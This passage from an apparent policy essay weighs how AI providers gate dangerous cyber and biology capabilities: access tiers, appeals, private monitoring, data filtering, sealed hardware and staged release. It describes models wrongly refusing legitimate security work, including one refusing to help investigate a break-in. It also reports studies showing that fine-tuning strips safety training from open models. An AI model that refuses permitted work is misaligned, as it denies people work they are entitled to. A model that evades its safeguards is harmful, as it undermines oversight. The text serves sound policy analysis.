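| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and writing exploits | Evidence of professional testing, with a decision in two weeks or more |
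| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government, with no target date |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models | Stronger verification, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

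An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and describes their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for reporting a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report or client reference. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and the biology safeguards stay on in every tier.

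Some applicants are approved quickly. The security researcher Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked by Claude and then approved a few days after applying. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported an approval within three hours of a block, and guessed that the reason was public work tied to a particular organisation. Both seem to have used the earlier version of the programme, which had a single level of access. Helton also thought the remaining ban on writing ransomware looked more like a suggestion than a hard control. If he is right, much of the protection against misuse by approved users comes from the identity check.

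The tiers leave out several kinds of lawful user. Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers, although independent researchers find many software flaws. An individual in Daybreak Blue gets the standard refusals on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, so the most capable public models are the least helpful to them. A testing firm that opened six months ago and has no credentials cannot get Red Team Access, however good its staff are. A foreign electricity company that needs Specialized Access has to go through a review involving the American government.

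OpenAI has tried to make cost less of a barrier. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the company committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and support, which helps defenders who qualify but can't pay. People who don't qualify may still benefit indirectly, because OpenAI lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic similarly lets approved firms use its model to do security work for customers who receive the results but don't prompt the model themselves.

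Providers can also change the tiers at short notice. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added further levels, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. It later replaced those levels with Blue and Red, and told existing individual users to get a hardware key by 1 October or lose access. Users had no say in the new requirement, though it was sensible given how many attackers use stolen accounts. Nor does a commercial contract guarantee anyone a place in a programme. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it decides what counts as a violation.

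### Tiers that a regulator would run

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies to administer the tiers instead. The first tier is for deliberately limited learning models, which anyone could download and use anonymously. The second is for more capable research and development models, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. The third is for frontier models. Developers would keep the weights private and host the models for vetted organisations, with a record of every use.

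A regulator would rate each system on four things: its capability (C), how autonomously it acts (A), how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The system goes into the highest tier that any of the four indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

This prevents a developer from getting a dangerous model into a low tier by calling it educational, but it also puts some modest systems in the top tier. Toh and Jain assign anything offered for operational use in critical infrastructure to at least the third tier, where nobody may publish a model's weights. A small model that schedules repairs for an electricity grid could fall under the same rule as a frontier model, even if it could do little harm.

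Toh and Jain's proposal covers models in more detail than the people who would use them. They say that access to frontier models should depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, but they don't explain how a regulator would judge these or what a refused applicant could do. Anthropic, by comparison, tells researchers applying to its programme which documents to send and roughly how long a decision will take. Giving a regulator control of the tiers would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest, but it wouldn't by itself make the decision fairer.

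Another problem is that Toh and Jain's definition of the right amount of access leaves out the risk from concentrated power. They let X stand for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), and propose that a regulator permit the largest X at which expected risk stays within a set tolerance. In their model, control gets weaker as X rises, so narrower access is always at least as safe. But the risk from concentrated power grows as X falls. If a regulator counted both risks, the safest X might lie in the middle, and for a very powerful model, no X might keep the total risk acceptable. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They think a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers would manage this problem without removing it.

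### An outside body that sets the rules

Toh and Jain compare their preferred international body to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical standards that computers use to communicate. The comparison only partly fits. Companies adopt IETF standards voluntarily because their products are useless if they can't connect to everyone else's. A provider gains nothing similar by admitting a customer it would rather refuse, so a standard for access would need the force of law.

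Shevlane suggested two forms that an outside body could take, a central repository for models or a standard-setter for providers that run their own. He thought the repository would particularly help university laboratories that can't afford to build their own controls. I think standards are better for companies that already have good controls, because the body that writes the rules could not also switch off every model.

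Under outside standards, the power to decide what counts as a good enough reason for access moves from the provider to an outside body. The provider can still act against misuse because it keeps its filters, its monitoring and its ability to suspend accounts. But a provider that may no longer refuse a qualified researcher could get around the rules by ending the researcher's contract for commercial reasons, as Anthropic's ordinary terms allow with 30 days' notice. The standard would therefore have to cover terminations as well as applications.

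The body might also be too cautious. If it admits someone who then attacks a hospital, newspapers will report the mistake, but few people will notice if it refuses a researcher who would have found the flaw before the attacker did. Requiring it to publish how many applicants it refuses, and how many of those decisions a reviewer later reverses, would make wrongful refusals easier to see.

No independent body of this kind exists for frontier models. Specialized Access is the closest existing arrangement, since Anthropic doesn't decide alone. But its partner is the US government, and there is no sign that the government's support could get an applicant in over Anthropic's objection. Because either of them can refuse an applicant, access is harder to obtain than if only one of them decided.

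### Notice, reasons and appeal

A less ambitious reform would leave the decision with the provider but require it to tell users when it restricts them, explain why, and let someone independent reverse the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI already do parts of this, but each reviews its own decisions. Anthropic emails applicants its decision and lets those it refuses apply again after seven days. It also invites approved users to report mistaken blocks through a form so that its staff can review them, according to a letter published by one of its customers, Fintable (2026). OpenAI asks users whose clearly defensive requests are blocked to contact its support staff.

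An outside appeal moves the final decision from the provider to the reviewer. The provider can still suspend access while the appeal is pending, so an attacker gets no extra time. The effect on errors depends on how the two decisions are combined. Suppose the provider wrongly refuses 5 per cent of lawful applicants and wrongly admits 10 per cent of malicious ones, and an outside body independently makes mistakes at the same rates.

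| Who decides | Lawful applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | 5% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 9.75% | 1% |
| Either can approve | 0.25% | 19% |
| The provider, with outside appeal | 0.25% | 10.9% |

The last row assumes that every lawful applicant who is refused appeals, but only a tenth of the malicious ones do, because an appeal means answering questions from someone trying to find out who they are. Appeals would then correct nearly all wrongful refusals and let in few extra attackers. If every malicious applicant appealed, 19 per cent would get in, the same share as when approval from either body is enough. A state's hackers might well appeal every time, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence when the capability is more dangerous.

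If a provider explains exactly which words triggered a filter, attackers learn how to rephrase their requests. The provider could instead tell the user only the general category, such as "exploit development", and give the full explanation to the reviewer, but the user would then have to contest the decision without knowing all the reasons for it.

The number of appeals is another difficulty. At half an hour each, the 398,000 that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take 199,000 hours, or about 215 people working full time for six months. Providers could pay for that many staff, but a small tribunal could not handle so many appeals. A legislature might begin with verified professionals and organisations that depend on a model, although that would again leave out ordinary subscribers, who have the least influence over a provider.

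### Monitoring that hides the conversation

The provider could also see less. Shevlane mentions a sniffer dog as the standard example of this kind of privacy, since the dog signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, announced in August 2026, is supposed to work similarly.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps prompts and answers either on infrastructure the customer controls or encrypted on OpenAI's servers with keys that only the customer has. If software finds a suspicious pattern across related interactions, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer. By November, OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak told customers who combine zero retention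 with GPT-6 Cyber to check that the system was set up, so it was no longer only a proposal.

Anthropic's scheme for keeping monitoring data in the customer's own cloud, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, goes further by sending flags from Anthropic's software directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 enterprise customers, but it was not yet generally available in early December.

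Both systems stop the provider from reading what its customers write, and let customers see suspicious activity first. They also limit what a government can get from the provider, because OpenAI can't hand over conversations it can't decrypt. Police would have to go to the customer, who would then at least know about the request.

Anthropic's design works well against a thief who has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning. Filters that block requests in real time would still apply, but they miss the patterns that the stored data is meant to reveal. The provider therefore has to vet these customers carefully, so only organisations it already trusts get the privacy. OpenAI's signal is better suited to customers that OpenAI doesn't trust, because OpenAI can act on the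 signal itself.

But a provider that sees only a category and a severity can't tell whether an alert is mistaken. When misuse is rare, a detector flags many innocent people, who are usually cleared by human review, but here the provider's staff can't see the content. OpenAI lets customers share content if they want to appeal, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to prove their innocence. An independent reviewer could reduce this loss of privacy by reading the content and telling OpenAI only the result.

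A narrow signal also doesn't limit what the software looks for. A program that reports only "possible malware" today could report "possible journalism about the army" after an update, without revealing a word of the article. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees such as remote attestation, in which a computer proves to outsiders which program it is running. He lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved challenges. Attestation can show that the program has changed, but someone independent still has to check that the new version looks only for what the rules allow.

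### Several hosts under common safeguards

The remaining change is to let several companies run the same closed model, so that a user refused by one can go to another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, but this only lets users choose who supplies the computing. Customers of all three who want fewer cyber restrictions must apply through Anthropic's portal, and Anthropic alone decides who gets access to the model's more dangerous abilities.

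To make the hosts independent, the developer would license the model to each of them and let each choose its own users, while an auditor checked that all of them met the same minimum safeguards. Control over individual customers would pass from the developer to the hosts, who could still monitor, suspend and update, unlike someone who downloads open weights. This is the least developed of the four changes, and I'm not aware of any large provider that has offered it. The hosts would need an agreed way to measure whether their safeguards were good enough, but Anthropic points out that developers and governments don't yet have a shared framework even for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

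The hardest question is what the hosts should tell one another. If they share nothing, a banned attacker can move to the next host, but if they share a list of banned users, someone banned by mistake at one host loses access to all of them, and the hosts behave like a single company. They could share descriptions of attacks instead of names. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes privacy-preserving fingerprints for sharing threat information between AI services. A host that recognised a fingerprint could block the attack without learning who had tried it elsewhere. The hosts might then share a user's name only after an independent reviewer had confirmed serious misuse.

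More hosts also mean more places from which someone could steal the weights. If each of five hosts has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4.9 per cent. The extra risk would not be worth taking for a model that could help start a pandemic, but would perhaps be acceptable for one whose main danger is that it finds software flaws a few months before open models can.

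The three tests for an access regime show where each change is weak on its own.

| Arrangement | Does it stop a malicious user? | Does it stop the provider cutting off lawful use at will? | Does it limit a government acting through the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers run by the provider | Better than open sign-up, since users must reveal who they are | No | No, and identity records make it easier to target people |
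| Rules set by an outside body | As well as the provider's existing controls do | Partly, if the rules also cover terminations | Only if the body is independent of the government |
| Notice, reasons and appeal | Yes, if suspension comes first | Yes, if the reviewer is quick and can reverse decisions | Only if courts can also review government orders |
| Monitoring that hides content | Less well if the customer is the attacker | No | Partly, because the provider has less to hand over |
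| Several independent hosts | Less well unless they share attack patterns | Yes, for any one host | Only if some hosts are in other countries |

### A researcher refused by mistake

An independent researcher in Brazil suspects that a flaw in a common infusion pump would let an outsider change a patient's dose. The manufacturer won't act without proof. She buys a second-hand pump and asks a hosted model to help confirm the flaw, but the model refuses because her request resembles a request to write an exploit.

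Under Anthropic's current programme, she would apply for Defense Access and might have it within two days. That tier covers checking a vulnerability, but writing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which she can't apply for as an individual. If the filter kept mistaking her request for exploit writing, she could report a false positive, but if Anthropic's staff disagreed, she would have nobody else to ask.

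With all four changes in place, the outside body's rules would allow an individual with a record of responsible reporting to test equipment they own. The host that refused her would have to tell her so at once and name the category. She would send her evidence and the relevant part of her conversation to the independent reviewer, and the host would see only that an appeal was under way. Meanwhile, she could try a second host, which would have her verified identity but no record of the first host's suspicion. If the reviewer found in her favour within, say, three days, the first host would have to restore her access and count the mistake in its published error rate.

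A criminal might use her stolen passport to make the same request. The second host might admit him too, a risk that comes with giving her a second chance. But he would have to pass a live identity check, and if he then moved from one pump to a hospital's network, the host could suspend him and send a fingerprint of the attack to the other hosts. He would probably get further than under a single strict provider. How much further depends on how well the hosts monitor, and nobody has tested such a system.

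The arrangement would also require a standard-setter, an appeals body, several licensed hosts and an auditor to help one researcher with a pump. This is justified only if wrongful refusals are common or serious. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, which suggests that such refusals can be serious. The paper nevertheless recommends that developers keep models with offensive abilities closed and check customers' identities thoroughly, though it warns that gatekeepers could restrict access unfairly.

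### The state as the new gatekeeper

The main objection to these arrangements is that a government will usually be the one to appoint the outside body, license the hosts and enforce the right to appeal. The company's power over users might then pass to the state. Governments are in some ways more dangerous gatekeepers, because they can make a refusal apply to every company, so the customer can't switch to another.

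The American government has already acted as a gatekeeper without such a system, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. It does not seem to have had clear rules even for its own agencies. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 technology leaders at federal agencies lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get and use the model. So a system with published rules would not necessarily give officials more power, and it might make them use openly a power that they already use informally.

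Published rules can still be bad ones. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and related technology, added intrusion software to their list. Happe and colleagues describe how this hindered ordinary security research, such as sharing details of vulnerabilities across borders. Researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to implement the controls as written, and negotiators narrowed them. Correcting the mistake took years, but critics could fight the rule because they could read it, unlike the organisations kept away from Mythos.

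The usual reply to the objection is to divide the state's authority. A legislature could define the dangerous capabilities, an independent body could write the access rules, a separate tribunal could hear appeals, and courts could check that all of them had stayed within the law. An official could then cut off a lawful user for long only if several institutions agreed or failed to intervene. Emergency orders could expire after a week unless a judge saw the evidence and renewed them. Under that rule, the order that made Fable unavailable for 19 days would have needed a judge's approval to continue past the first week.

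This protection is real but uneven. Judges often defer to governments on national security, especially when the evidence is secret. Dividing authority achieves little if one president or party appoints everyone involved. It can also restrict access too much. If each institution can refuse access but none can grant it alone, every added safeguard against the state makes it harder for the researcher in Brazil to get access.

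She also can't vote in the United States and may have no right to sue there, a problem that no American court is likely to solve. An international body could help. Happe and colleagues suggest one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they think an AI arms race is more likely in the current political climate. Until governments agree to such a body, her best protection within hosted access would be a host outside American jurisdiction. That host would probably have to run a model developed outside the United States, because an American developer could not license its model to the host against its own government's wishes.

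## Weights released with limits built in

External rules, appeals and licensed hosts can protect the researcher in Brazil, but with all of them someone still controls her access. A developer could instead limit the model before releasing its weights. If the copy she downloads can't help anyone make a biological weapon, nobody has to watch what she does with it or keep the power to take it away.

Shevlane's argument that there is no sweet spot applies to developers who hold back part of a finished model. A developer who instead limits what the model learns gives users the complete model, so his argument doesn't settle whether that approach can work.

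### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text used in its main phase of training, so a developer can try to limit what it learns about dangerous subjects by removing text on them before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

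The researchers built a two-stage filter. First, a program searched every document for terms typical of papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses. About 92 per cent of the documents passed and needed no further check. A small model trained on expert-labelled examples could then check the rest and reject those it classified as relevant to biological weapons. The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing required for training.

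For most of the training text, however, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents. They preferred throwing out harmless biology to letting something dangerous through. They used the second stage only for some models, on a smaller batch of text that came last in training.

The researchers tested the models with questions about virology, bioweapons and laboratory methods, as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading.

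They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, so a company could adapt such a model to its own work without accidentally undoing the filtering.

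But filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Another defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made the models much worse at using such passages. No defence that the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is reassuring if the user needs a single fact, but less so if they need a model to combine and explain a hundred papers, as people increasingly use models to do.

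The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and tested only on factual questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep knowledge of a subject out of a model, but not how much harder this would make building a weapon.

### The price of putting it back

Computers can run ten thousand training steps quickly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text and the skill to use it.

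The researchers' own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Such models help biologists design proteins, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions about others. The effect was larger in bigger models, but restoring the lost ability on the main measure cost only about $80 even for the biggest.

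The computing needed for recovery rose faster than the model's size. A model with 20 times as many parameters took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to restore. Nobody has measured the cost for a language model the size of Kimi K3. If the $80 cost rose only in proportion to size, which is a simplifying assumption, restoring K3 would cost between about $3,000 and $75,000. The lower figure is based on only the parameters K3 uses for each token, and the higher one on all of them. Either sum would deter a curious teenager but not a state. The cost would be higher if it kept rising faster than size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

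Finding the right text may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and that really dangerous material would need rarer expertise. For protein models, most of the relevant data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that society may also have to control access to the models or the data.

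Relying on the effort and expense of restoring a model's knowledge has a further problem. Only one person has to do the work, because anyone who restores the knowledge can publish the resulting model. The effort the first attacker needs is therefore a poor guide to what later attackers will need. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already produced thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled. Someone who restores knowledge of biological weapons may be less willing to share it, and download sites can remove the files they find.

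Better filters may make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words rather than whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Like Maiwald and colleagues, they found that filtering had more effect on larger models.

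Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little dangerous text mislabeled as safe might be enough to teach them dangerous knowledge. They propose training a model to store chosen knowledge in a separate set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea in models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run could produce versions with different kinds of knowledge for different users. A developer could publish a version without the dangerous knowledge and keep the full one for tiered hosted access. Virologists would then get the model they need only if the developer approved them.

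### Safeguards that resist removal

Most open models retain dangerous knowledge but are trained to refuse requests for it. To make those refusals last, a developer can train the model against simulated attempts to remove them. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a well-known method of this kind, in 2024. According to O'Brien and colleagues, tests by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that same year, along with later tests, showed that TAR's safeguards held up poorly under further training and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities.

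The same thing has happened to other methods. Casper and colleagues found that people who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences withstood around several hundred steps. The most recent broad test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found at least one highly effective way to defeat the safeguards of all 21 open models it examined, including five with added defences.

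Filtering lasts longer than refusal training, probably because refusal training changes a finished model's behaviour more than its knowledge. An attacker only has to bring out what an unfiltered model already learned, but has to supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks. A developer who publishes an unfiltered model should therefore assume that somebody will remove its refusals.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

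OpenAI made that assumption in August 2025, before it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI produced versions that almost never refused, trained one to be good at biology and another at hacking, and didn't release any of them.

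| Comparison | Altered model for biology | Altered model for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, a closed model | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Worse or no better on every test |
| Other open models | Generally the best, by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline |
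| Hardest task | Finding those mistakes | Five simulated networks, none of which any model got through without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model didn't reach "High" capability in either field. For biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI released the weights.

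The study showed that, on OpenAI's evidence, gpt-oss wasn't very dangerous without its limits, though it didn't show that the limits were durable. A finding of low danger is a better basis for releasing weights than a refusal rate, because it still holds after an attacker has modified the model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

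OpenAI was judging its own product, though, and the result applied to one model at one time. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so they may have underestimated what attackers could already do. They warned that a series of releases could together bring open models to a dangerous level, even if each added little. By 2026, open models such as K3 were close to the best closed ones, so a developer couldn't use the 2025 result to justify releasing a model that capable.

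### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving the text on a subject probably leaves most of its facts in what remains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant text.

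They could do so because dangerous biology is fairly specialised. A model needs precise facts about certain viruses and methods to help with a weapon, and those facts appear in a small share of documents. Most users never ask about them. A doctor can get help with a patient's medicines, and a student with cell division, from a model that lacks information on making a virus spread more easily. Vaccine researchers lose something, but they are a small, identifiable group who could get the full model another way.

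Hacking has no comparable set of facts to remove. Before repairing a flaw in a program, someone has to find it and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses how to favour defenders, lists offensive skills beside their defensive counterparts, such as writing malware beside writing security tools, and gathering intelligence on a target beside monitoring threats. A filter that removed the offensive skills would also remove much of what defenders need.

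The problem has already appeared in experiments. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), researchers marked hazardous passages in training text instead of deleting them. For cybersecurity, though not for biology, they had to add 4,173 other documents on the subject, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless questions too. Casper and colleagues call filtering an open question for skills as closely linked as attack and defence.

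Hacking ability is even harder to filter out because it depends partly on general ability. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. A model that improves at these things will be better at office work as well as at breaking into computer networks, so no developer will filter out a trait like persistence.

Filtering is therefore most promising for biology, where a single release might do the most harm and defenders are slowest to respond. Even there, it helps only while attackers can't download a comparable unfiltered model. Every developer near the frontier, including those in China, would have to filter. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, and one exception could undo most of the benefit within that time.

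### Weights for vetted holders

A developer could also leave the model's knowledge intact and choose who gets a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests this for models that are too dangerous to give to everyone but have clear scientific value. Its examples of this kind of access are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and the UK Biobank, which holds medical information about volunteers. Such repositories check who is asking and require them to meet security standards before they use the data.

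Researchers would get nearly all the benefits of open weights. A university with a copy could study the model's internals, retrain it and keep its questions private. The developer could still end the licence, but would have to rely on the university to delete the file.

The comparison with medical data fails if a file leaks. A leaked health record can seriously harm the people it describes, but a leaked model gives strangers new ways to harm everyone else. If 200 universities each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the weights to fewer institutions, but then only a privileged few benefit.

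Contracts don't prevent misuse by the holders either. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. They also suggest "sandboxes", where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its raw weights. Sandboxes protect the weights better, but whoever runs one can close it, so they are a form of hosted access that lets researchers do more with the model. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not be safe at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

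### Sealed machines and who keeps the keys

Sealed hardware is meant to keep the weights from leaking. The user owns the machine and keeps it on their premises, but the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest works this way, and the key goes only to machines that have proved they meet the developer's conditions. The user sends prompts and gets answers, but can't copy or retrain the model.

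If a model is locked to particular hardware, the developer can require the machine to run a filter that the user can't remove, and the developer doesn't have to read any prompts. This suits a hospital that can't send records to an outside company. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether locking models to hardware could be useful, and expect it to help in niche cases at best. The machines are specialised and expensive, and an attacker who has one at home can spend months trying to open it.

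A related method keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than K3 has. Another method leaves part of the model on the developer's server, so the user still depends on that server. If that part is small, attackers can also easily reconstruct it.

Whoever issues the keys decides whether a sealed machine keeps working. If the key were permanent, nobody could stop a malicious user who had received it. If the machine were designed to shut down on a signal from the developer, a malicious user could block the signal by disconnecting the machine from the internet. For revocation to work, the key has to expire and the machine has to request a new one. The developer can then cut off the user by not issuing it.

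If a model's key must be renewed every 30 days, an attacker could keep using the model for up to 30 days after the developer decided to stop them. A hospital losing access would have the same time to find a replacement, if the developer told it at once. Daily renewal would stop attackers sooner, but it would give the hospital almost no warning, and a long network failure could also shut down its model.

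The chipmaker also has power, because the machine proves its identity with certificates that ultimately come from the chipmaker, which could in principle make the proof fail. A hospital that owns an ordinary chip can run an open model on it even if the chipmaker objects, but with sealed hardware it may need continuing approval from both the developer and the chipmaker. The American government could give orders to either company if that company were American.

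The three tests show the difference between a limit in the model and a limit that depends on a key.

| Arrangement | Does it stop a malicious user? | Can the provider cut off lawful use at will? | Can a government restrict use through the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, filtered | It slows down those who lack data or skill, mainly in biology | No | Only by deciding what the model learns before release |
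| Open weights with safeguards added later | Hardly, once someone has removed them | No | Only before release |
| Weights for vetted holders | Only if no holder misuses or leaks them | It can end the licence but not disable the copy | Yes, through the licence, if the holders obey |
| Sealed hardware with the developer's keys | Yes, unless they break the seal or get round the filter | Yes, at the next renewal | Yes, at the next renewal |

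The June 2026 order that withdrew Fable from everyone would have disabled sealed copies as their keys expired. It could not have disabled copies of a filtered open model, because nobody can recall open weights after release, even if the filter fails.

Filtering still gives the developer the power to decide, before release, what the model won't know. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety methods, warns that filters can suppress any information a developer considers unwanted. A government could order a company to filter out information about a massacre as well as information about a virus. Users of an open model would have some protection, because they could supply the missing history in a prompt or add it by further training, though a bioterrorist could get round a filter in the same ways.

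For sealed hardware, the best protection against abuse is to divide the keys among several organisations. If n organisations each hold a share and k of them must approve a machine's next key, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to cut the machine off. With five organisations in different countries and three approvals required, any three could stop an attacker by refusing, but a government that controlled only two could neither cut off a hospital nor keep an attacker's machine running. This arrangement is hypothetical, and it would protect the hospital only if the chipmaker couldn't override it. The five organisations would also have to be willing to judge each case before the keys ran out, so users would still depend on other people's decisions, though no longer on one company's.

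## Weights released after defences are in place

A developer can filter much of the dangerous biology out of an open model, but it can't do the same for hacking, and sealed hardware leaves somebody in charge of the keys. The developer could instead host a new capability first, let defenders use it to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit, and publish the weights once the fixes are in place. If this works, the developer's power over its users lasts for months instead of indefinitely.

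### The argument for a head start

Most proposals for making AI safer try to control which capabilities exist or who can get them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that societies should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. They compare this to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

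They expect controls on the capabilities themselves to weaken as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match that performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. A rule against a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day private individuals.

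Society can adapt at several points between an attacker's plan and the damage. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who sends a company's staff fake emails to steal its secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, teach staff to spot the emails, or plant false documents so that a successful thief learns less. These defences take time to arrange, so they recommend staged release. They also suggest using the newest models to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker, widely available models.

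*Asymmetry by Design* calls this kind of early help for defenders "differential access". It recommends promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to riskier ones, and reserving the most dangerous for a few selected defenders. Denying defenders a capability altogether can backfire, because attackers may steal a similar model or download one that is only slightly less capable. The paper suggests prioritizing defenders whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers.

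Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds a political reason in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that people can do without a protector when defending is easy, but when attacking is easy they either suffer catastrophes or accept a protector who then stays in charge permanently. If he is right, better defences would reduce both the damage from misuse and the need for a provider that watches everybody.

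### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

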